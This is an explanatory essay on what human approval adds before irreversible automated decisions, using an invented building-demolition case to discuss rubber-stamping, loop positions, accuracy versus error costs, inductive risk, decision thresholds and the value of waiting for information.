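# Human judgment before irreversible automated decisions, and how it differs from model accuracy

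## What the question asks

Many organisations now let software estimate something about a person, a place or a payment, and then act on the estimate. Some of these acts are irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore what was there before, or that doing so would take too much money or time to be worthwhile. A common safeguard is to require a person's approval before the software acts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator on software agents that carry out tasks by themselves, recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. What this approval adds is a separate question from how often the software is right, though the two are easy to confuse.

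In an invented case, a city wants to clear derelict buildings. A model uses electricity records, returned mail and street photographs to estimate a very high probability that nobody lives in one building. An official sees the figure on a screen and clicks "approve", and a crew demolishes the building the next morning.

An automated decision to demolish a building raises three questions. The first is whether the output was right, meaning that the building was empty. The second is whether anyone made a judgment before the crew arrived, which requires a person who weighed this building and the consequences of a mistake about it, and who could have refused. The third is who is accountable for the demolition, which requires a person who could have stopped it and was in a position to understand it. When everything goes well, people tend to treat a yes to the first question as an answer to all three.

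Suppose the building was empty, and the official, who had a long queue that morning, approved every item without opening a file. The output was right and nobody got hurt, but the official made no judgment about the case and would have approved it even if a family had been asleep upstairs. Approving outputs without judging the case is usually called rubber-stamping. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), treats such a process as automated in effect. The human step changes nothing if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

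Suppose the official did open the file, noticed that the electricity readings were old, and sent an inspector, who found the doors boarded up and the rooms empty. The official considered the consequences of a mistake, waited another week for objections, and approved. But a family moved in the night before the crew came. The output and the act were both wrong, even though the official had judged carefully before approving.

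Neither version settles who is accountable for the decision. In the first, the official clicked, but a manager may have set the pace of the queue, and the council chose the model. In the second, the official can give good reasons but may still be accountable for what happened.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) draws a related distinction between the legitimacy of an outcome, of the procedure behind it, and of the structure that sets a system's objectives. It holds that the three overlap but that none reduces to another. Its example is a hiring tool that recommends applicants from each group at matching rates but gives them no way to correct a result. The distinction fits the demolition case only loosely, because a procedure can publish its criteria and hear objections, as the paper calls for, and still end with an official who approves the decision without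 reading it.

### Outputs and accuracy

A model's output is whatever it produces from the data it receives. Examples in the EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The demolition model's output is a prediction, given as the probability that a building is empty. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes many outputs about people as statistically informed guesses and tells organisations to record them as guesses, so that nobody later mistakes them for facts. A high probability that a building is empty is also a statistically informed guess, and it does not settle whether the building should be demolished.

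Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct. Developers measure it by running the model on cases whose true answers they already know, usually cases kept out of its training, and counting the correct outputs. The ICO calls this "statistical accuracy" because data protection law already uses "accuracy" for the duty to keep personal records correct. For buildings that inspectors have already visited, the city would compare the model's answers with what the inspectors found. The resulting figure describes the whole batch of buildings, so even a high figure doesn't show whether the output for a particular building is correct.

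Accuracy can also overstate how useful a model is when one outcome is much more common than the other. The ICO gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless, because no genuine message gets through. Similarly, if nearly every address on the city's list is vacant, a program that labels them all "empty" will be highly accurate but will never find an occupied house.

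Accuracy counts two kinds of error equally. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that isn't there, and a miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is. The demolition model looks for empty buildings, so its false alarm is an occupied building that it labels empty, and its miss is an empty building that it labels occupied. A miss leaves a derelict building standing for another year, but people may lose their home or their lives after a false alarm.

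Statisticians measure false alarms and misses separately. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine. For example, if nine of ten messages in the spam folder are spam, precision is 90%. Recall is the share of genuine cases that the model finds. If an inbox receives ten spam messages and the filter catches seven, recall is 70%. Raising one measure often lowers the other. Which to favour depends on who bears the consequences of each error. The ICO gives the example of a system that screens CVs. A false alarm there wastes an interview, while a miss denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job.

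ICO also cautions that some tasks have no checkable truth, only the opinions of the people who labelled the data, as with whether a post is offensive. Whether a building in the city is empty is at least a matter of fact. But ICO also warns that conditions can change after the test. If a shelter closes and people begin moving into vacant buildings, the accuracy measured last year is a poor guide to false alarms this year.

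### From an output to an act

A model's prediction does no damage until a person or system acts on it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They argue that a model that scores a loan application differs, in law and in risk, from an agent that declines it and files the refusal.

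*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of a decision at a public employment service. An algorithm uses facts about a job seeker to predict, for example, their chance of finding work within three months. It then uses the prediction to recommend a treatment, such as a training course. A caseworker reviews the recommendation and chooses the treatment the person gets. The outcome depends on both that treatment and the person's circumstances. The caseworker may know things that the algorithm does not, but may also bring prejudices that the algorithm was meant to keep out.

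A process needs a threshold, a rule or a person to move it from one step to the next. A threshold is the probability above which a system or person acts on an output, and where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A rule combines the output with other conditions, for instance that the building is above the threshold, has no registered tenant and is not a protected monument. Real systems mix these, and so does the invented example. A threshold determined which buildings appeared on the official's screen, the official clicked, and a rule turned the click into a demolition order to the crew. The click was the only step after the model scored this building that could have gone differently.

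### In, on and over the loop

People who write about automated systems usually describe the human part by its position relative to a "loop". Three positions recur.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | In the demolition case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each act | The act does not happen | The crew gets no order until the official clicks |
| On the loop | Watches and may intervene | The act goes ahead | Orders go out every evening unless the official blocks one |
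| Over the loop | Sets goals and reviews totals | The system continues under the old goals | The official chooses the districts and reads a quarterly count of demolitions and complaints |

The image of a loop doesn't fit decision systems very well. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to robotics, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller moves the machine, and the sensor picks up the effect of the movement. Decision systems generally lack that return path. Demolishing a building, for example, sends no signal back to the model unless someone arranges for one. The phrase "human in the loop" also has more than one origin, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026): in aviation the human was a user who had to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons someone who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning a source of feedback for further training. A person who labels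 photographs for the city's model is in the loop in the machine learning sense but has no say in what happens to any building.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to drop the spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop and ask what the person's contribution causes. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without them, and on the loop if they can redirect a process that runs by default. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the computer gives the human a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of role the person has. If an official is off sick, demolitions that need their approval stop, while demolitions they can only veto go ahead.

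A person's position in the process does not establish whether they exercised judgment. If a decision cannot proceed without an official's sign-off, that official is in the loop even when they approve a whole queue unread. Someone on the loop, who can intervene but need not approve each decision, may study a case closely, find nothing wrong and leave it alone. That person had no causal effect on the result but may well have made a judgment, even though to an observer it can look the same as inattention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and counts doing nothing among the things an overseer may decide on.

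One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, though someone may have adjusted the braking sensitivity beforehand. People with different aims can also hold different positions. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish the official who sets the strategy from the caseworker who decides cases, and point out that caseworkers with wide discretion can undo what the official wanted from the algorithm.

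The vocabulary is not settled, so it helps to check how each document defines its terms. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, an earlier Singaporean text, uses "over the loop" as a synonym for "on the loop". The ethics guidelines on the European Commission's website use "human-in-command" as well as "in the loop" and "on the loop". For agents, IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or only observes and may audit afterwards.

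### Why better models leave the question standing

Suppose the city replaces its model with a far better one whose outputs are very rarely wrong. This doesn't show whether officials exercise judgment before approving a decision. An official who approves everything unread will have a record as good as the model's. One who studies each file will also approve nearly everything, because nearly everything deserves approval. As the model improves, it becomes harder to distinguish these two officials by their results.

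A system's good record may make human judgment rarer by contributing to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, describes this bias as over-trust in a system "that has performed reliably in the past".

Organisations also plan to reduce human involvement as a system's record improves. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a shift to on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, described building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". This makes sense if the person was there to catch errors, since there are now fewer to catch.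 But if the person was there to ensure that someone considered each case, a low error rate is not evidence that they are no longer needed. An interviewee in defence surveillance faced this second kind of requirement, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions regardless of what the technology can do.

A lack of judgment is not in itself a defect. The ride-hailing company Grab, one of PDPC's examples, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute with no person reviewing them, and a poor match does little or no harm. For public agencies, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient", because an agency's authority also rests on giving reasons, letting people take part and allowing review. That claim is about governments, and it concerns procedure more than an official's thinking. Someone who cares only about how many occupied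 houses are demolished could reply that if the number is the same under the careful official and the careless one, the residents have no reason to prefer either.

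## From a probable output to an accepted risk

Even if the only concern is how many occupied houses a city demolishes, someone has to decide how sure the city should be that a house is empty before it sends a crew. A more accurate model doesn't settle this, because the model gives a probability and the city must either demolish the house or leave it standing. At some point a person or a rule has to treat "probably empty" as good enough to act on, given how bad a mistake would be, and this step is called acceptance. Philosophers call the chance of accepting something false, or rejecting something true, inductive risk. Their main arguments about it began in the 1950s and concern scientists, but they carry over to automated decisions with little change.

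### Rudner's argument

In the 1950s many philosophers granted that values influence which problems a scientist picks, but held that the testing of a hypothesis was free of them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter the testing too. The argument has four premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
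3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science, and not only as citizens or parents. Rudner compares two quality-control hypotheses, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles isn't defective. People would rightly demand more evidence about the drug. Rudner also wonders how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists required before setting off the first atomic bomb, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question that way.

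The argument is about what acceptance involves, so it doesn't imply that every scientist stops to think about ethics. Rudner worried that scientists who ignore these choices still make them, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". One of his examples is the significance level in statistics, the risk of error a researcher tolerates in a test. He quotes a textbook's admission that the usual levels, such as 5%, became established without any rigid theoretical justification.

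In the demolition case, the hypothesis is that nobody lives in the building. Electricity records, returned mail and photographs never completely verify it, and a better model only brings the probability closer to one. Whoever approves the demolition accepts the hypothesis, whether or not they think about what would happen if it were wrong.

### Deriving the threshold

Decision theory can turn "strong enough" into a number. Let p be the probability that the building is empty. If the city demolishes an empty building, it gains B. If it demolishes an occupied one, it loses L. If it leaves the building alone, it gains and loses nothing. The expected value of demolishing is then

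pB − (1 − p)L

The city should act only when this is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L / (L + B)

Suppose B is 100 and L is 10,000, in whatever unit the city uses to compare outcomes. The threshold is 10,000 / 10,100, or about 0.990. Even at p = 0.98, demolishing has an expected value of 98 − 200 = −102. At p = 0.995, the expected value is 99.5 − 50 = 49.5, so the city should go ahead.

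The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. A council that adopts these figures treats 100 correct demolitions as making up for one wrongly demolished home. Many people would reject that exchange. If they set L at 1,000,000 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.9999.

The same reasoning can produce a very low threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces its formal use in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The paper cites an American guideline under which doctors should consider preventive drugs once a patient's five-year probability of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. By the formula, that threshold implies that failing to treat someone who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating someone who won't.

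The formula assumes that p is right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 99.5% of the buildings it scores at 0.995 are empty. If only 97% of them are, each demolition at that score has an expected value of −203, even though the score is above the threshold. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for an inspector, which matters most when the act is irreversible.

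### What accuracy leaves out

A model's accuracy does not include B or L. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark score as an average of the errors on individual test cases, and accuracy weights all those errors equally.

Take 1,000 buildings, of which 900 are empty and 100 occupied, and suppose that the city demolishes every building a model labels "empty". With the same B and L as before, three imaginary models give these results:

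| Model | Accuracy | Empty buildings demolished | Occupied buildings demolished | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 880 | 0 | 88,000 |
| Y | 98% | 900 | 20 | −110,000 |
| Z | 95% | 850 | 0 | 85,000 |

X and Y are equally accurate, but relying on Y would be worse for a city than demolishing nothing. Z makes more than twice as many errors as Y but is a much better choice, because all its errors leave derelict buildings standing.

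Choosing by accuracy also requires an assumption about losses. To be right as often as possible, the city should label a building "empty" whenever p is above one half. The formula gives that threshold only if L equals B, meaning that destroying somebody's home is as bad as leaving a ruin standing for another year. Dominitz and Manski point out that applied work often uses a conventional threshold such as one half for everybody, although the best threshold can differ between groups. The city might similarly want a higher threshold for an apartment block than for a garden shed.

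### Could the expert stop at a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for all uses can't serve both. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because then the veterinarian wastes usable vaccine. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can combine it with the losses in their own case.

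Decisions based on the same model output can need different thresholds. The city's demolition office could use the vacancy estimate, and so could a team deciding which buildings to inspect. A threshold of 0.990 makes sense for demolition but not for inspection, because visits are most useful when it is unclear whether a building is vacant.

Someone still has to decide whether to act on the probability. Jeffrey imagines a person who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. In a bet, this person can match the stake to the belief by offering odds of no more than 4 to 1 that the ice will hold. A skater can't limit the risk this way, because nobody can arrange to "fall in only part way" if the ice breaks. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, Jeffrey's calculation favours trying the ice. By the same calculation, the skater should stay on shore if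 falling in would be more than four times as bad as skating is good. A demolition crew is in the same position as the skater, because it can't act on an estimate of 0.98 by demolishing 98% of a building and sparing whoever is inside.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that stating that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the need for a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. Philosophers still disagree about whether his answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities.

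Rudner's point matters in practice when a model works near a demanding threshold. Suppose the model gives a group of buildings a 0.992 probability of being empty, just above the city's threshold, and the city wants to rule out a true figure of 0.985, which is below it. If inspectors visit 100 of these buildings, they should expect to find an average of 0.8 occupied buildings in the first case and 1.5 in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the cases apart. Even 1,000 visits would find about 8 or about 15, with some overlap due to chance. Someone has to decide when the city has checked enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey's division of labour can still hold, but the people who supply the probability have already made a smaller decision of the same kind.

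They could supply a range instead. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends reporting bounds when the data and credible assumptions don't support a single figure. Suppose the probability that a building is empty is between 0.97 and 0.995. The threshold lies inside that range, so the formula can't settle whether to demolish. The city needs another rule, and adopting one means choosing how cautious to be. It could choose the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for someone who knew the true probability. Demolishing could fall short by as much as 203 and leaving the building alone by as much as 49.5, so this rule favours leaving it alone.

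### Believing and acting

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in papers from 1960 and 1962, objected to Rudner on different grounds. He distinguished between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act. A person can believe that a building is empty, for example, and still refuse to demolish it. Someone who wants only the truth needs some caution before believing a hypothesis, but doesn't need to weigh the harm that acting on it might cause.

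Critics reply that this picture of inquiry is unrealistically pure. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), however, take a position close to Levi's in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that scientists can set thresholds for evidence by science's own standards without being arbitrary. They also argue that a statistical test only establishes whether the data show an effect, while scientists accept a theory after many kinds of test. In their view, bringing in social values would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people disagree more stubbornly about values than about evidence. They treat whether evidence suffices for a practical decision as a separate question.

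Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi disagree about whether scientists have to consider losses in their work as scientists, but none of them thinks that a probability alone can justify an act. Approving a demolition is a decision about how to act, so losses count whichever of them is right. Levi's distinction between believing and acting also helps to describe a mistake that officials can easily make. An official who sees 0.98 and concludes that a building is empty has formed a reasonable belief, but is mistaken to treat that belief as sufficient grounds for sending the crew.

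### Who sets the losses in a model

Some developers state the losses openly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. It assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence and a loss of β to wrongly taking one out, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + β). It tests seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, so the threshold ranges from about 0.91 down to 0.10. The results it discusses use β = 0.5, for a threshold of two thirds. Because the value is stated, a surgeon who thinks 0.5 is wrong can argue for another.

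The losses are often harder to find, and philosophers disagree about how far value judgments reach into a model. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argued that building a model to sort cases into two classes is an attempt to minimise the inductive risk of its intended uses. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, objects to the assumption that values affect only the data and the final decision, because it overlooks design choices within the algorithm. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some of the arguments for such views too hasty, but agrees that designers can't put an algorithm into practice without making some value judgments that go beyond the search for truth.

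One thing to check is the target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites a well-known model for allocating care to high-risk patients, whose developers used health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. A very ill person who seldom gets treatment has low costs, so such a model can score them as healthy. The city would make a similar mistake if it defined "empty" as "has used no electricity for six months", because that definition includes a family whose supplier has cut them off. Raising the threshold wouldn't protect this family, since the model could correctly give a very high probability that they have used no electricity.

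Labels can also reflect a judgment about which errors are worse. The philosopher Heather Douglas described pathologists who examine tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and have to classify borderline samples as cancerous or not. Their choice favours industry if they call all of these samples harmless and public health if they call them all malignant. The inspectors who label the city's training data face the same problem when they find a mattress in a building but no people. If they label such buildings "empty", the model's later probabilities will reflect their tolerance for risk, and the official who reads those probabilities won't know it.

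Developers sometimes deliberately build the losses into training by penalising one kind of error more heavily. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this practice on chest X-rays, with pneumonia cases weighted 99 to 1. They compared a network trained with this weighting to one trained without it, whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. The network trained without the weighting did better even by the 99-to-1 standard, in every run and at every stage of training. They found the same in a second task, classifying everyday images. Their explanation is that the weighting pushes all predictions towards pneumonia, which reduces the reward for learning to tell the cases apart. Two tasks don't establish a general rule, but they offer some engineering support for Jeffrey's division of labour. Developers can train the model to estimate the probability and apply the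 losses afterwards, where other people can see and change them.

A language model may have no line of code or setting that contains the losses. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, identified only about 48% of emergencies in a set of written cases and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. Yamin and colleagues asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, were good at ranking the cases by urgency, but they differed in how high the probability had to be before they recommended emergency care. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency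 was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it identified rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

The threshold explains only part of the failure, because using GPT-5-mini's own probabilities should have caught emergencies that the service missed, at the same rate of false alarms. Still, the implied weight of a missed emergency relative to a false alarm varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that upgrades its software could therefore change its balance between missed emergencies and crowded waiting rooms without anyone deciding to.

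*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) says that delegating decisions to a model "also delegates authority to the preferences that govern its choices". Asking the model is an unreliable way to learn what losses it uses. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the losses implied by models' decisions in four diagnostic tasks and compared them with the losses the models reported. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred losses matched 82% of its decisions and the reported losses 24%. Stating in the prompt which losses to use usually moved decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. In the later triage experiments, several more capable models followed the stated losses closely, though Claude models shifted less than the researchers had asked.

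### When the system does the calculation

One might object that this is an argument for better software. Once the city states B and L, a system can compare p with the threshold by itself, and will do so more consistently than an official with a long queue.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They gave small language models yes-or-no decisions based on 20 datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and education, and stated how bad each error would be. When asked for an immediate answer, the untrained models chose an act that contradicted their stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases. After training on worked calculations, three of the six models made this mistake in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. Mistakes remained more common when the payoffs were described in unfamiliar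 ways.

So the objection is right about the choice itself. Given p, B and L, the formula determines the better act, and a person adds nothing by repeating the calculation. An official who still wants to refuse must think that one of the figures is wrong or that the formula leaves something out.

The same experiments also show that the calculation depends on costs that have to be supplied from outside. In one case, a college has to decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.091. Another version leaves out the cost of unnecessary support and adds an irrelevant sentence about how long the support takes. Without that cost there is no threshold, however good the probability is. The correct response is to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. After training,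 the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 85% to 99.7% of cases.

If the system also estimated the losses, perhaps from court awards, surveys or the council's past decisions, the choice of source would partly determine whose losses count, even if the system estimated them well. The sources would give different answers. Past decisions would reflect the council's earlier priorities, and a survey of homeowners next to derelict buildings would probably give a different L from a survey of people who have slept in them. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues hold that no single cost ratio is right for everyone, since different ratios may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who held that society, not the economist, is responsible for specifying what counts as social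 welfare.

It also matters who answers for the figures, particularly when the gain and the loss fall on different people. Neighbours benefit from a cleared site, while a family whose house is wrongly demolished loses its home. Suppose the crew destroys an occupied house that had a well-calibrated 0.995 probability of being empty. The system made no error in its calculation, but the family can ask why the council put the loss of a home at 10,000, and who agreed to a threshold at which about one demolition in a hundred would destroy one. The council may have set that figure years earlier for every building in the city, and the formula doesn't require anyone to reconsider it for this one.

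## What changes when a decision cannot be undone

The threshold formula represents the loss of a home as a single number. If the council enters 10,000, the formula gives the same answer whether the city could correct the mistake within a week or never. It also leaves out the option of sending an inspector first. Neither simplification does much harm when mistakes are easy to correct.

### Degrees of irreversibility

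To tell irreversible acts from reversible ones, it helps to ask how far anyone can restore what was there before. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them and whether anything can serve as a substitute. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs in one direction, so someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Every act is irreversible in that sense, so that definition cannot distinguish one act from another.

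For a decision about a person, the main questions are whether anyone can restore the loss, at what cost, how soon, and whether the person will live to be compensated. A bank that wrongly blocks a card can unblock it in minutes. A welfare agency that wrongly stops a payment can later repay it in full, but if the landlord has already evicted the claimant, the money doesn't bring back the flat. If a city wrongly demolishes a house, it can build a new one in a year or two, but it can't replace the family's photographs. An elderly tenant may die before a court settles the claim, and if the demolition killed someone, any compensation goes to other people.

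The same act can be more reversible for one party than for another. An insured council may be able to resolve a wrongful demolition with a settlement, while the tenant still has no home. People can also disagree about what counts as restoring something. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming, where a secondary forest may later grow that looks just like the old one but has different ecological features. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. Perhaps for this reason, "irreversible" often carries a value judgment. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a literature review by Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, found that the term has normative as well as descriptive uses.

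The size of a loss and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. Sunstein mentions the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but gives no reason for special precautions. A bank that sends ten million pounds to the wrong company may recover the money the same day.

### Lost flexibility and unique things

In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have two different ideas in mind. One is lost flexibility. Someone who commits to an irreversible act can no longer respond to what they learn later, so it can be worth paying something to keep the choice open. The other is that some things are unique. People don't value a species, a beach or a friendship the way they value money, and nothing else can replace them. Such things still aren't infinitely valuable, since people will give up only so much to protect them. Sunstein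 notes that irreversibility also matters in public health and medical practice.

Destroying something irreplaceable and committing before learning more are separate problems, and a decision can involve only one of them. Suppose a city wants to demolish an old chapel that everyone knows to be empty and that historians have studied for decades. Nobody expects to learn more by waiting, but the city would still destroy something it could never replace. By contrast, a company that builds a factory with only one possible use may regret committing its money too early, even though the factory is not unique.

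An occupied house raises both concerns. The council may need a figure such as 10,000 to compare demolishing the house with leaving it standing, but paying the family that amount wouldn't put them back where they were. Sunstein accepts that people can't avoid putting some value on unique things, at least implicitly, and that calling them unique doesn't determine what the value should be. He asks only that whoever sets the value understand what kind of thing is at stake.

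If every loss is irreversible in some sense, a rule against irreversible losses would forbid nearly everything. It would forbid the demolition because a family might be inside, and it would also forbid leaving the building up because a wall might fall on a child. Sunstein makes this objection to crude versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious threats before the science is certain. Measures against climate change, for example, may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. He concludes that such a principle should apply only when the harm is serious as well as permanent and the precaution does not cost too much. Economists have worked out how to calculate how much it is worth paying for flexibility.

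### The value of finding out first

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. Officials who preserve the forest this year can still log it next year, but they can't undo logging it now, even if they learn next year that it was worth more standing. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, which Claude Henry also described in 1974. Economists call it quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

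The OECD works through a similar choice between preserving a forest and turning it into farmland. Officials who wait will find out whether the forest contains something very valuable, such as useful genetic information. If it does, preserving it is worth 320 in total and converting it later is worth 140. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth only 60 and converting it is still worth 140. Waiting lets officials choose the better option in either case, while converting the forest at once gives up any chance of the 320.

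Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define the gain as a difference between two expected values, which in simplified notation is:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

In the first term, the decision maker learns the facts and then picks the better option. In the second, they pick the option that looks better on average, without learning anything. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has learned the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a city that cares only about average results can have a reason to wait.

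Quasi-option value can be considerable even when the irreversible option looks much better on average. In a partly hypothetical example, Fisher and Hanemann consider a Mexican mountain tract where a wild, perennial relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefit of developing the tract at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. But breeders might turn the plant into a much cheaper crop, and the chance to find out adds $0.328 billion to the value of preserving the tract. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

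The same reasoning applies to a building with a 0.995 probability of being empty. With the council's figures of 100 for the gain and 10,000 for the loss, demolishing it now is worth 49.5 on average. Suppose that the city can first pay 5 for a search that finds 95% of occupants and never reports someone who isn't there. The city would then destroy a home only if the building was occupied and the search failed, which has a probability of 0.005 × 0.05, or 0.00025. Searching first is worth:

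99.5 − (0.00025 × 10,000) − 5 = 92

Now suppose that the building is a mobile home, and that the crew tows it to a depot instead of crushing it. If the owner turns out to be living there, the city can bring it back and make good all the harm for 200. The gain from clearing the site is still 100. The expected values are then:

| If the city makes a mistake | Act now | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repair it, and the loss is 10,000 | 49.5 | 92 |
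| The city can repair it for 200 | 98.5 | 94.45 |

The model's output is 0.995 in all four cases, and its accuracy doesn't change. Whether the city should search depends on what it can do about a mistake afterwards. If the crew has towed a home away, the city learns of the mistake when the owner phones and can still act on it, but after a demolition the call comes too late. A search that never missed anyone would therefore be worth 50 before a demolition but only 1 before a tow, which is less than the search costs.

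A better model could eventually make the search unnecessary. With these figures, the city should search before demolishing unless the probability that the building is empty is above about 0.9995, which is much stricter than the threshold of 0.990 without a search.

By this calculation, a city can be cautious about irreversible losses and still act. If it searches and finds nobody, it goes ahead with the demolition. If the only thing at risk were a shed's contents, worth 200, their loss would be permanent, but the figures would be the same as for the towed home, so the search wouldn't be worth its cost. That conclusion depends on the 200 being right. If the shed holds somebody's only pictures of a dead parent, the figure is wrong, and the city can't discover that from the calculation.

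### When waiting doesn't help

Waiting has this value only if someone can use the time to resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD points out. In the demolition case, a search that costs 5 is worthwhile only if it finds more than 10% of occupants. An official who spends a week rereading the electricity records that the model has already used may find none. If so, the cost of the search reduces the value of the city's decision from 49.5 to 44.5.

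The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) gives one other reason to delay: the act may become more beneficial later. For example, the city might wait because a shelter is about to open nearby. If neither reason applies, the city would face the same decision next month with the same information.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what officials learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land, which is reasonable for research on a wild plant. But a city can't learn whether clearing derelict buildings reduces fires if it leaves them all standing. It could start with a few buildings that inspectors have searched thoroughly. MichaelA similarly suggests trying a smaller or more reversible version of a risky act.

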